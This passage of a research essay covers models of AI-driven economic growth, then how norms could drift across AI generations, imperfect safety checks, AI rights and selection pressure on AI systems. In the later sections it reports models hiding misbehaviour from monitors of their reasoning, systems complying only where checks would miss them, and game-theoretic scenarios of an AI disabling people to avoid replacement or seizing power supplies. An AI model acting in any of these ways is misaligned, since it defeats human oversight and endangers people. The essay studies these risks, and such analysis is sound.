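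gw infers that five to six months separated OpenAI's March 2026 base model from the one behind GPT-6.2, and cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. The five-to-six-month figure is the nearest thing to a public estimate of generation time for pretraining, but it rests on guesses about which models share a base. It also covers only one interval, so it can't show whether generations are getting shorter.

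Even exact dates could mislead, because companies develop several systems at once. Suppose a system takes 12 months from first design to deployment and the company starts a new one every six months. New systems then arrive every six months, but each arrives when its successor is already half finished, so the first system it can help develop from the beginning arrives 12 months after it does. Researchers also need time to put a new model to use, and dprkay expects that delay to be fairly long. A company can shorten the wait by using a model internally before releasing it.

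Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, with separate figures for pretraining and for the later training on problems with checkable answers. Several years of these reports would show whether generation times are getting shorter and how close they are to a minimum.

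## Whether faster AI progress raises total output

METR and OpenAI measure how fast AI systems improve, not how much more an economy can produce with them. AI efficiency could double every few months while output kept growing at 2% a year, if the better systems did only tasks that were already cheap and plentiful. Whether output grows faster depends on the share of production and research that machines can do, and on whether the extra output pays for more machines and research.

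### When output pays for research

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe this second feedback loop with one equation for output and one for ideas. In a slightly simplified form, the equations are

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

dA/dt = δ K^κ S^(1−κ) A^(1−β)

The number of workers, L, and the number of human researchers, S, stay constant. K is the stock of machines, including those that run AI. The exponent α is the share of production tasks machines do, and κ (kappa) is the share of research tasks they do. Technology, A, here raises the productivity of machines and people equally.

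Suppose researchers improve technology by 1%. Output rises by 1% straight away. People invest part of the gain in machines, the machines produce more, and part of that becomes machines again. In the long run, output and capital both rise by 1/(1−α)%, or 1.5% if machines do a third of production. The additional machines raise research effort by κ/(1−α)%. Meanwhile the next 1% improvement has become about β% harder to find. With a constant number of people, growth therefore accelerates if

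κ / (1 − α) > β

Neither exponent has to reach 1 for growth to become singular. For example, if machines did half the tasks in production and half in research, the left side would equal 1, which is enough for any β below 1.

Once investment can buy AI workers as well as other machines, doubling both doubles output. Doubling technology too quadruples output, because technology multiplies what the workers and machines produce. Economists call this increasing returns to accumulable factors.

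The AI feedback loop is Kremer's loop with machines in place of people. The human loop stopped when higher incomes led to smaller families, and machines have no such turning point. Their owners could still decide to consume more and invest less, but investment has never fallen the way birth rates did.

How demanding the condition is depends on β. If λ is 1, the US economy as a whole has a β of about 3.1.

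| Share of production that machines do (α) | Share of research they must do for growth to accelerate (κ) |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | impossible |
| 1/2 | impossible |
| 0.7 | 93% |
| 0.8 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 31% |

If people still did half of production, the economy would not accelerate even if research were fully automated. With fully automated research, acceleration requires an α of at least 0.68, the figure that Erdil and Besiroglu reached in 2023. So at economy-wide values of β, acceleration requires automating both research and production.

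But β is estimated from the record of human researchers, and it may not apply to AI. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is that each new cohort of researchers must learn more before it can add anything, which might matter little for an AI system that can absorb far more of what is already known. The other is that researchers find the easy ideas first. AI would still have only the harder ideas left to find, so this part of β would remain.

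### Several fields of research at once

An average β for the whole economy also hides enormous differences between fields. Progress in one field can help another. For example, better chips make it possible to run more AI researchers, who can then work on software, chips or crops.

Davidson and colleagues therefore model the economy as a network of research sectors. In the technological feedback loop, progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the economic feedback loop, which Aghion and colleagues describe, higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning super-exponential, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas, even if neither is strong enough alone.

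To see how the loops add up, suppose AI labour depends on the efficiency of AI software, how much computing a dollar buys, and how much the economy can spend on computers. If AI labour rises by 1%, research effort in each field rises by 1% times AI's share of the work in that field. Technology eventually rises by that increase in effort times the field's returns to research. The last column shows the resulting further increase in AI labour.

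| Field | AI's share of research | Returns to research | Further rise in AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | 100% | 0.9 | 0.90% |
| Computer chips | 5% | 5 | 0.25% |
| Everything else | 5% | 0.3 | 0.02% |
| Total | | | 1.17% |

The returns of 5 for chip density and 0.3 for the US economy are estimates from Bloom and colleagues. The other numbers are assumptions, including a long-run multiplier of 1.5 from technology to output in the last field. In this example, with software alone, each 1% of extra AI labour would lead to only 0.9% more, so the effect would fade. Adding a twentieth of chip research would make each round larger than the last.

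This matters for software, where the estimated returns were close to 1. If other fields contribute even a little, software no longer has to reach the threshold for acceleration alone. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

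Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in the other sectors, and growth still becomes singular within six years.

The simulation's six-year date for infinite output is unrealistic, because Ord's proof shows that infinite output would require generation times to shrink towards zero. The simulation is useful only for studying growth before the singularity. Delays matter in that period too, because the strength of the feedback loops determines whether growth accelerates but not how soon.

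### Tasks that hold back the rest

Machines have been taking over production tasks for two centuries. In the simplest model of automation, from Joseph Zeira in 1998, long-run growth in output per person is the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α, where α is both the share of tasks automated and capital's share of income. More automation should therefore raise both growth and capital's share. In the United States, however, neither growth nor capital's share rose much for most of the twentieth century.

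Aghion and colleagues explain this with the Baumol effect. When machines take over a task, its product becomes cheap, and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Spending shifts to what is still expensive, mostly work done by people. In one of their simulations, machines gradually take over almost every task, yet capital's share of income settles at around a third.

The equations above leave this out because they assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. An economy whose tasks are complements is like a hospital. Even if AI did all the paperwork, the hospital could treat only as many patients as its nurses, beds and operating theatres allow.

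Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out an extreme case. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share s of all spending, and machines start to do those tasks in unlimited amounts. If nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Work that machines now do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
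|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (a third) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All human labour (two thirds) | 1.6 times | 3 times | 27 times |
| 95% of spending | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%, and infinitely productive cognitive labour would raise it by less than 20%.

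The calculation slightly understates the gain from automation because it leaves the displaced workers idle. Cognitive workers earn about half of all labour income. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double, and at σ = 0.3 output would rise by 48% instead of 19%. Output would rise further as investors built more equipment for them to use. But retraining clerks as nurses, for example, would take time, and even 48% is a modest gain from infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

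Some bottlenecks are physical rather than human. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times as fast since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power plants, by contrast, have become only modestly more efficient, because thermodynamics limits how much of a fuel's heat can become work. A superintelligent AI engineer would face the same limit. But it could speed up research into physical technology, and output could then explode if no law of nature prevented it.

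Rapid replacement may even create a bottleneck. In another model in the same chapter, each innovation requires one step that machines can do and another that needs human researchers. A firm profits from its innovation only until the next one displaces it. As machines shorten the first step, that period shrinks, and firms have less reason to pay people to do the second. In the limit, where innovations follow each other without a pause, the private return to human research falls to zero and growth tapers off. There is little sign of this so far, as developers still invest heavily despite the rapid obsolescence that Zhang and colleagues measured.

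### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much growth automation has produced so far by asking which tasks machines took over in American industries and how quickly machines and people improved at those tasks.

Research on automation finds that replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to output at first. A firm makes the switch when the two cost the same, so it saves no money immediately. The gain comes later, because newer machines keep getting better at the task while workers improve little. At individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people.

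Growth therefore comes from a succession of machines that automate new tasks, rather than from any one machine. Jones and Tonetti illustrate this by holding the set of automated tasks at its 1950 level while letting machines and people improve as they actually did. Without new automation, at least 87% of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks already automated, but the remaining tasks would have limited growth.

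The estimate rests on weak evidence. Nobody keeps records of which tasks firms automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines' lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 across private business. The 87% also depends on the elasticity, ranging from 57% at σ = 0.1 to 134% at σ = 0.5. A figure of 134% would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation.

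Jones and Tonetti project the future with a model in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run it once assuming that AI continues the pattern of the whole private economy since 1950, and once assuming that the entire economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where machines' lead over people grew by 9.5 points a year.

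| | AI continues past automation | The whole economy becomes like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Growth accelerates in both versions, but so slowly in the first that an economist living through it might not notice for decades. For the next 75 years, it makes little difference whether machines can eventually do every task, all but 3% of tasks, or something in between, but the paths diverge after that. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

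The second version starts at about twice the actual growth rate, so it describes a jump in growth that has not yet happened. Both versions assume that population grows by 1% a year. With a constant population, growth in the slow version would be even slower, because it depends on people for the tasks that limit growth.

### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist, but argue that they do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The dispute is then about whether automation will spread that fast, and the required speed can be roughly estimated.

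As machines take over tasks, the same number of people can concentrate on those that remain. Aghion and colleagues show that this can take the place of population growth. If machines take over a constant fraction θ (theta) of the remaining human tasks each year, the number of people per remaining task grows exponentially, even though the number of people does not. Research then proceeds as if its workforce were growing at a rate of θ/(1−σ).

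The table applies the formula at σ = 0.3.

| Time for the human share of tasks to halve | Equivalent growth of the human workforce |
|---|---|
| 40 years | 2.5% a year |
| 23 years | 4.4% a year |
| 10 years | 10% a year |
| 3.8 years | 30% a year |

By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people did 67% of tasks in the American private economy in 1950 and 19% in 2023, so their share halved about every 40 years. If the human share of research tasks fell at the same rate, automation would replace more than half of the 4.3% annual growth in research effort that the United States has relied on. To replace all of it, that share would have to halve about every 23 years. That pace seems easy to exceed, given what AI systems have learned to do since 2023.

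This may be growth theory's most direct answer to the question of growth without more people, and it doesn't require a singularity or a machine that can do everything. The supply of machine work must grow faster than the equivalent human workforce, or machines become the scarce input. Computing power has easily grown by more than 4% a year.

Explosive growth would require much faster automation. The same arithmetic, applied to production, gives the growth rate of the limit that human tasks place on output. For that limit to rise by 30% a year, the human share of *all* tasks would have to halve every 3.8 years, ten times as fast as it has since 1950. For growth to keep accelerating, the halving time would have to keep shrinking. The pace that Tadepalli estimated for software and research tasks would be far more than enough, but it is weak evidence of how fast AI could take over rewiring an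 old building or looking after a patient with dementia, two of the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades.

Explosive growth can't last forever if there is a task that machines can never do, but it could last for a generation. If people's share of tasks fell from 19% to 5% and stayed there, the ceiling on output would end up about seven times as high. Reaching that ceiling within 20 years would require growth of about 10% a year.

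### Forecasts for the next few years

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by orders of magnitude. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists older forecasts of 1.5 extra points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The high end includes models such as GATE (Erdil et al., 2025), from the literature on AI that can do everything people do.

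Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, represent this range in one model. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude. The model covers the United States until 2030, and AI can do only cognitive work in it. They present three scenarios, which they say are not predictions, and assign no probabilities to them.

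| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Growth in output | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Growth without AI would be 2%. The labour force grows by only a third of a percent a year in every scenario, so almost none of the difference comes from more people.

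Multiplying AI's share of the work (30%), its gain in logarithms (0.8) and labour's share of income (60%) gives a productivity gain of about 14%, close to the 13.4% in the full model's extreme result. The rest of the 32% rise in output comes mainly from investment, which leaves the capital stock 56% larger than it would have been.

Nearly all of the projected gain in output therefore comes from the assumptions about what AI can do and how widely people use it, and almost none comes from the feedback loop through research. In the extreme scenario, research effort rises by about a third, but by 2030 this has raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6%. Physical tasks hold research back, and even the full long-run gain of about 10% would take decades to arrive. Korinek and colleagues, who consider their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound, also assume that new ideas do not themselves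 lead to more automation. This removes the loop that produces the singularity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation. Anton Korinek is an author of both papers, so the contrast comes from what each model includes rather than from a disagreement between two groups of economists.

The 15% is also a rate for one year in which AI is spreading very quickly. In the model, AI can affect at most the 62% of work that is cognitive. Once AI was used for all of that work, further growth would have to come from larger gains on the same work, or from robots and research, which are left out of the model or have only small effects in it.

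Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively. They consider 4–5% a year a more reasonable baseline but stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They recommend thinking first about how large the economy would become at a given growth rate. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, which already sounds like a lot. At 16.6% a year, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

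They argue that double-digit growth requires five things to hold at once:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People go on spending heavily on what machines produce, rather than shifting to goods that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself grows explosively.

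The first two repeat the bottleneck argument, and the third is the demand problem that Imas raised earlier. The list is useful, but "all" is too strong for a single year of double-digit growth, because the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues reaches 15% with hardly any contribution from research. Keeping growth above 10% for a decade or more is different, because in a model where AI can do only cognitive work, faster research is one of the few things that could sustain it.

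| Forecast | Does research feed back into automation? | Work left to people | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | yes, across all sectors | shrinks fast enough | singular within six years |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-like economy | yes | shrinks quickly | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | no | most physical work and half of cognitive work | 15% in 2030 |
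| Moll and Imas | not enough for an explosion | a good deal, for many years | 4–5% for the next 10 to 15 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | yes | shrinks slowly | 2.5% in 2075 |

Moll has also put money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that he and Andrew Ho agreed in August with William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year at any time before the end of 2033. It stakes $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20%. Growth is measured from the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The agreement specifies that "per person" means per human being, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

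The bet's threshold is high enough that growth of 12% a year would refute Moll and Imas's forecast, but Moll would still win the bet. Under the extreme scenario, MacAskill would narrowly win in 2030.

### What the output data show

American output has not visibly accelerated. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 3.8% in the second quarter of 2025 and 4.4% in the third. The bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports slower growth in 2026, at 2.1% in the first quarter and 1.5% in the second.

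These figures are good evidence that explosive growth had not begun by mid-2026, but they are of little use for choosing between the forecasts. Growth moved by almost three percentage points within a year for reasons that may not involve AI, while the modest scenario adds less than half a point by 2030. Korinek and colleagues also start all three scenarios from the same estimates of AI's reach and use in mid-2026, and the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so an economist would expect a slow first half of 2026 in any of them.

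Moll and Imas warn that GDP may not fully capture how much better off AI makes people. Korinek and colleagues leave out AI's use in unpaid work at home, most of which GDP does not count.

Better evidence may come soon. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists expect the next year or two to show which path the economy is on, unless an unrelated shock obscures it. Korinek told Axios to watch how fast AI's abilities grow, how fast its use spreads, and how large the productivity gains are where people use it. AI's abilities grew dramatically in 2026. Its use and the resulting productivity gains start from a low base, since Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for only about a tenth of the work it could affect.

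## How norms could pass from one AI generation to the next

All of these growth models assume that AI systems keep working for people, however often developers replace them. This requires each new system to follow human norms and serve people, even when it could gain more resources or copies of itself by not doing so.

### Three reasons to follow a rule

Three hypothetical AI systems manage company accounts under a rule that they must report their own mistakes. The first reports them because it values honesty, as the people who wrote the rule do. The second reports them because customers drop systems that hide mistakes. The third reports only the mistakes that an auditor would find anyway. Their records may look the same in an ordinary year.

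| Why the system complies | When it breaks the rule | What has to last as systems change |
|---|---|---|
| It shares the human value | by accident | the value, in every new system |
| Keeping the rule pays | when breaking it pays better | the reward |
| It only appears to comply | when the check would miss it | a check that it cannot fool |

If AI systems follow rules because they benefit from doing so, developers do not have to pass on any values, since each new system has the same incentives in its environment. Shared values have to persist each time one system replaces another, but they would still protect people after those incentives disappeared.

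Models that only appear to comply are already a practical problem. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

### How copying errors add up

Suppose each AI generation learns a norm from its predecessor and keeps 99% of it, for example by following a rule in 99% of the cases in which its predecessor did. After n generations, 0.99ⁿ of the norm is left. One human generation may contain 25 to 120 AI generations.

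| Kept at each replacement | Left after 25 generations | Left after 120 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 78% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 89% |

AI systems could lose as much of a norm in 30 years as people would lose in at least 3,000, if people passed it on once per generation and equally well. To keep 90% of a norm through 120 replacements, each generation would have to keep 99.91% of what the previous one passed on.

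The calculation assumes that nothing restores what is lost. If each generation also recovered a tenth of whatever was missing, the norm would settle at about 91%. Even weak correction therefore makes a big difference, provided it works every time.

### Training each generation against a written standard

A developer can also train every new system against the same human-written text. If this training gets each system to follow 99% of the text, the 120th system will still follow 99% of it, because it was trained against the text rather than the 119th system.

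Checks need a fixed reference for the same reason. A developer who approved every successor that kept 99% of its predecessor's good behaviour would approve all 120 generations, and the last would keep only 30% of the original's. A developer who instead required each system to keep at least 95% of the original's good behaviour would reject the sixth generation. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for self-improving systems, measures drift from the initial model to catch large changes that build up in small steps.

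In practice, AI training combines copying earlier models with following a written standard. *Claude's new constitution* describes a document that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, which Anthropic uses at several stages of training. Claude also uses the document to write training examples and rank possible answers, and these can be used to train later versions. One generation of AI therefore helps interpret a human-written standard for the next.

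AI models may pass on some traits without anyone intending it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers picked up the trait, even after the researchers had filtered out references to it. Nature Asia notes that the traits were simple and the mechanism is unclear. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that abilities can pass in the same way. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27% to 60% after it was trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests. There was almost no effect when the student had a different base model from the teacher (9.5% against 9.3% for a comparison model).

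If that holds generally, norms could pass this way through repeated updates of one base model, but not to a new base model. However, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. *Beyond Owls* also used LoRA, so its results don't rule out that explanation.

Public text can also carry a trait from one company's models to another's. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting were enough to make a model from Meta behave like Sydney.

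### When people cannot check the result

A written standard stops errors from adding up only if somebody can tell whether a new system meets it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each AI generation helps researchers estimate the risk that its successor secretly pursues goals of its own. If the risk looks low, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps assess the next one.

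They worry that this could fail even if no AI system sabotages the work. Researchers cannot safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so they must judge it from indirect tests. People are often bad at such judgements, and an AI system trained on their approval will tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

Several tests can also share a flaw. If three tests each miss a problem 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it once in a thousand cases. If a shared flaw makes them fail in the same cases, all three miss it once in ten. AI researchers that share weights and training data are more likely than human researchers to have the same blind spots.

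In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Here, the developer might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. The problem is smaller when a computer can score the result, which is why Anthropic restricted its automated alignment researchers to failures with an objective benchmark. It is much harder to score whether a system would still serve people if it no longer had to.

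In 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explored what happens when developers keep changing a system but always use the same imperfect checks. Suppose each AI generation has a 1% chance of picking up a serious fault, and the checks catch nine faults in ten. The developer repairs the faults that the checks find, but the others remain, because a check that misses a fault once will probably miss it again. The chance of a hidden fault is then about 2.5% after 25 generations and 11% after 120.

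In Clymer and colleagues' simulation of 10,000 AI agents, drift slowed over time because the checks removed the agents that changed fastest. Drift was much faster when few of the original agents were stable. They doubt that the hypothesis describes current AI systems. Good behaviour may be rare and fragile, but so is bad behaviour that passes every check, and nobody has shown that random changes lead from one to the other. Developers can also improve their checks.

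But if an AI system does the checking, the checks may get worse. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that retraining an evaluator on outputs it has already approved may reinforce its blind spots. Copying errors would then build up in the evaluator, even though the written standard never changed. Mathematical proofs that a system will preserve its goals apply only to idealised agents. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it is still unknown how well safeguards last through many successive updates to real systems.

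### Are AI systems our descendants?

Robin Hanson, whose 1998 growth model appeared earlier, expects AI systems to change their values as human descendants always have. The argument in *AI is Acceleration* (2026) has three premises:

- Descendants have become more capable than their living ancestors and have eventually won most conflicts with them.
- They have changed their norms and values, even when their ancestors disapproved.
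- AI systems are descended from us and inherit many of our features.

Hanson concludes that AI systems will, by default, change their priorities and win conflicts with people. To prevent this, people would need "unprecedented powers over descendants".

History supports the premise about power, but groups that lost power have fared very differently. Most old people keep their homes and savings, although younger people could take them by force. Hanson's other examples are less comforting. In Info-Tech Research Group's interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he points out that farmers replaced foragers and industrialists replaced farmers.

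Values have changed, but some norms last much longer than others. In the same interview, Hanson expects law, trade and money to continue indefinitely because they are so useful. This suggests that AI systems are more likely to keep norms that benefit them than norms that benefit only people.

The weakest premise is that AI systems are descendants. Parents cannot choose which values a child will end up with, but developers can already choose an AI system's training data, test the system before release, retrain it, or go back to the previous version. A reader made a similar reply to Hanson's earlier essay *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), arguing that if we can build robots that value obeying the law, we can give them other values as well.

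The reply is convincing as long as people make the choices and can check the results. It is weaker once AI systems design their own successors. Developers also compete and may choose whatever sells best.

Hanson's more recent work on human culture gives another reason for concern. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarises his argument that norms stay useful only if there are many different cultures and the bad ones die out quickly enough to offset random change. A few companies build the leading AI systems, so the systems vary little, and they change very fast. Competition removes unpopular models quickly, but popular models don't necessarily have good norms.

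Hanson does not offer any of this as a reason to stop AI. He cares little whether the future shares his values and mainly wants it to contain many more lives as meaningful as ours. Someone can therefore accept his forecast and still disagree with him about whether to resist it.

### Law instead of shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argues that people should worry less about what AI systems value and more about whether they obey the law. Someone who had to emigrate would look for a country with useful work, cheap goods and protection from theft and violence, rather than choose one by how its people answered a survey about values.

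As long as AI systems are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson wants them to be skilled, law-abiding trading partners. Later, people would be more like retirees abroad, who have little work to offer and live on what they own. Hanson thinks this arrangement could last if AI systems kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with people.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain why AI systems might have a reason to keep the peace. They start with a conflict over replacement. In their example, which uses illustrative payoffs, a company gains by replacing a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%, but the old system can pursue its goals only if it avoids replacement. Each side can try to disable the other permanently or leave it alone.

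| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | people 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | people 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off in peace. A treaty would not solve this, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

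Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI system could then trade, say, a vaccine design for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

The trades do not make peace certain. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which yields 1,000, than by trying to trade, which yields nothing. Salib and Goldstein also ignore that people and AI systems may value later gains less, and suggest that this would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. Trade is worth more than an attack only if the loss per trade stays below 0.06%.

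Rapid replacement makes this harder. A system that traded once a day and expected its developer to replace it after three months would gain only about 270 from trade. It would have a reason to keep the peace only if it cared about its successors' gains almost as much as its own.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves, because a sudden increase in their numbers or abilities could upset the balance. But companies can copy and improve AI systems without giving them any rights, and the growth models assume they will.

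### If AI systems no longer need people

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something to offer. If they had only land and other resources to sell, this reason for peace would disappear once AI systems had bought them all. Salib and Goldstein therefore ask whether human work could stay valuable even if AI were better at everything.

An AI system short of computing power might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can save its chips for more valuable work. This is an example of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 of income.

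This works only if people do not use up what AI systems lack. People can live without AI chips but need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a living wage. If wages collapsed, as in Hanson's growth model, people would have to depend on their property.

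Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights would no longer keep people safe once human work loses its value, but Hanson thinks that property law could still protect them, as it protects retired people today. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* points out that such protection lasts only while those who hold most of the power remain committed to the law. People are probably safe if any group of powerful agents would keep that commitment, but AI systems may not keep it if it depends on human traits such as empathy or conformity.

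### Losing influence without a single break

The law and a written standard both depend on people having enough influence to uphold them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose this influence gradually, even without an AI takeover or a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

People influence society deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence it because others need them. In the United States, about 60% of output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so companies have to produce what people want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped bring about public schooling and wider voting rights. Ideologies, including harmful ones, have also needed living followers.

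If AI did most of the work, all these ties would weaken together. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace even more people. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that did not.

All of this could happen without any AI system breaking a rule, because every generation could pass its checks while the standard shifted towards what AI companies wanted. People might stay rich but have little influence, or AI systems might eventually outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

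*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technology advances without interruption while people lose power. Progress might slow if, as in Imas's model, weak demand gave companies less reason to invest. Voters might also act while they still had the power. The past is a limited guide because earlier machines left most of the thinking to people.

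## Whether competition between AI systems favours helping humans

If people lose influence over AI systems, the systems best at getting resources will be the ones that spread. A system that uses resources to help people has less left to make more copies of itself. Competition might therefore remove helpful behaviour over many AI generations without anyone intending it.

### The argument that selfish systems win

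Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, considers it likely that natural selection will favour AI systems over humans. Natural selection requires that systems differ, that traits carry over from one generation to the next, and that some traits help a system spread. AI systems meet these conditions because companies adapt them to different uses and copy the designs that work.

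Suppose most companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, and one company tells its agent not to get caught. That agent has more options. It may rarely use them, but it does better whenever breaking the law is profitable and nobody notices. Other companies then have to do the same or lose business. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic systems, less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

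"Selfish" describes a system's behaviour and does not imply that the system wants anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses the word for traits that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense.

Hendrycks also points out that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than on years, and imagines millions or billions of AI generations in a human lifetime. To fit a million generations into 80 years, each would have to last about 42 minutes. If each lasts three months to a year, a lifetime contains only 80 to 320 generations.

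The argument is entirely verbal, so we cannot use it to calculate how strong competition must be or how much help it would remove. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms that sustain altruism among animals and people, such as returned favours, may not work with AI. Lo and Zhao model one kind of returned favour mathematically, so we can calculate when it is strong enough to sustain altruism.

### A model in which helping has a cost

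In Lo and Zhao's model, lineages of AI systems compete for resources. In a normal AI generation, an instance earns enough to pay for m new instances. A *self-directed* instance spends all its earnings on new instances, while a *helpful* instance spends a share c on a service for people, such as public health, and so pays for only m(1 − c). The model is about help that costs more than it earns, since services that customers pay for in full would cover their own cost.

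With probability p, a failure hits every instance of a lineage in the same generation. The cause could be a flaw in their shared model weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. People then restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. At s = 1 they restore only helpful instances, and at s = 1/2 they are equally likely to restore either kind.

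The table gives the average number of instances that one instance leaves in the next generation. h_H is what an instance gets if people restore it, and h_A is what its lineage can restore by itself.

| | Normal generation | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful instance | m(1 − c) | s h_H + h_A |
| Self-directed instance | m | (1 − s) h_H + h_A |

Helping therefore costs something in most generations and pays off only after a failure.

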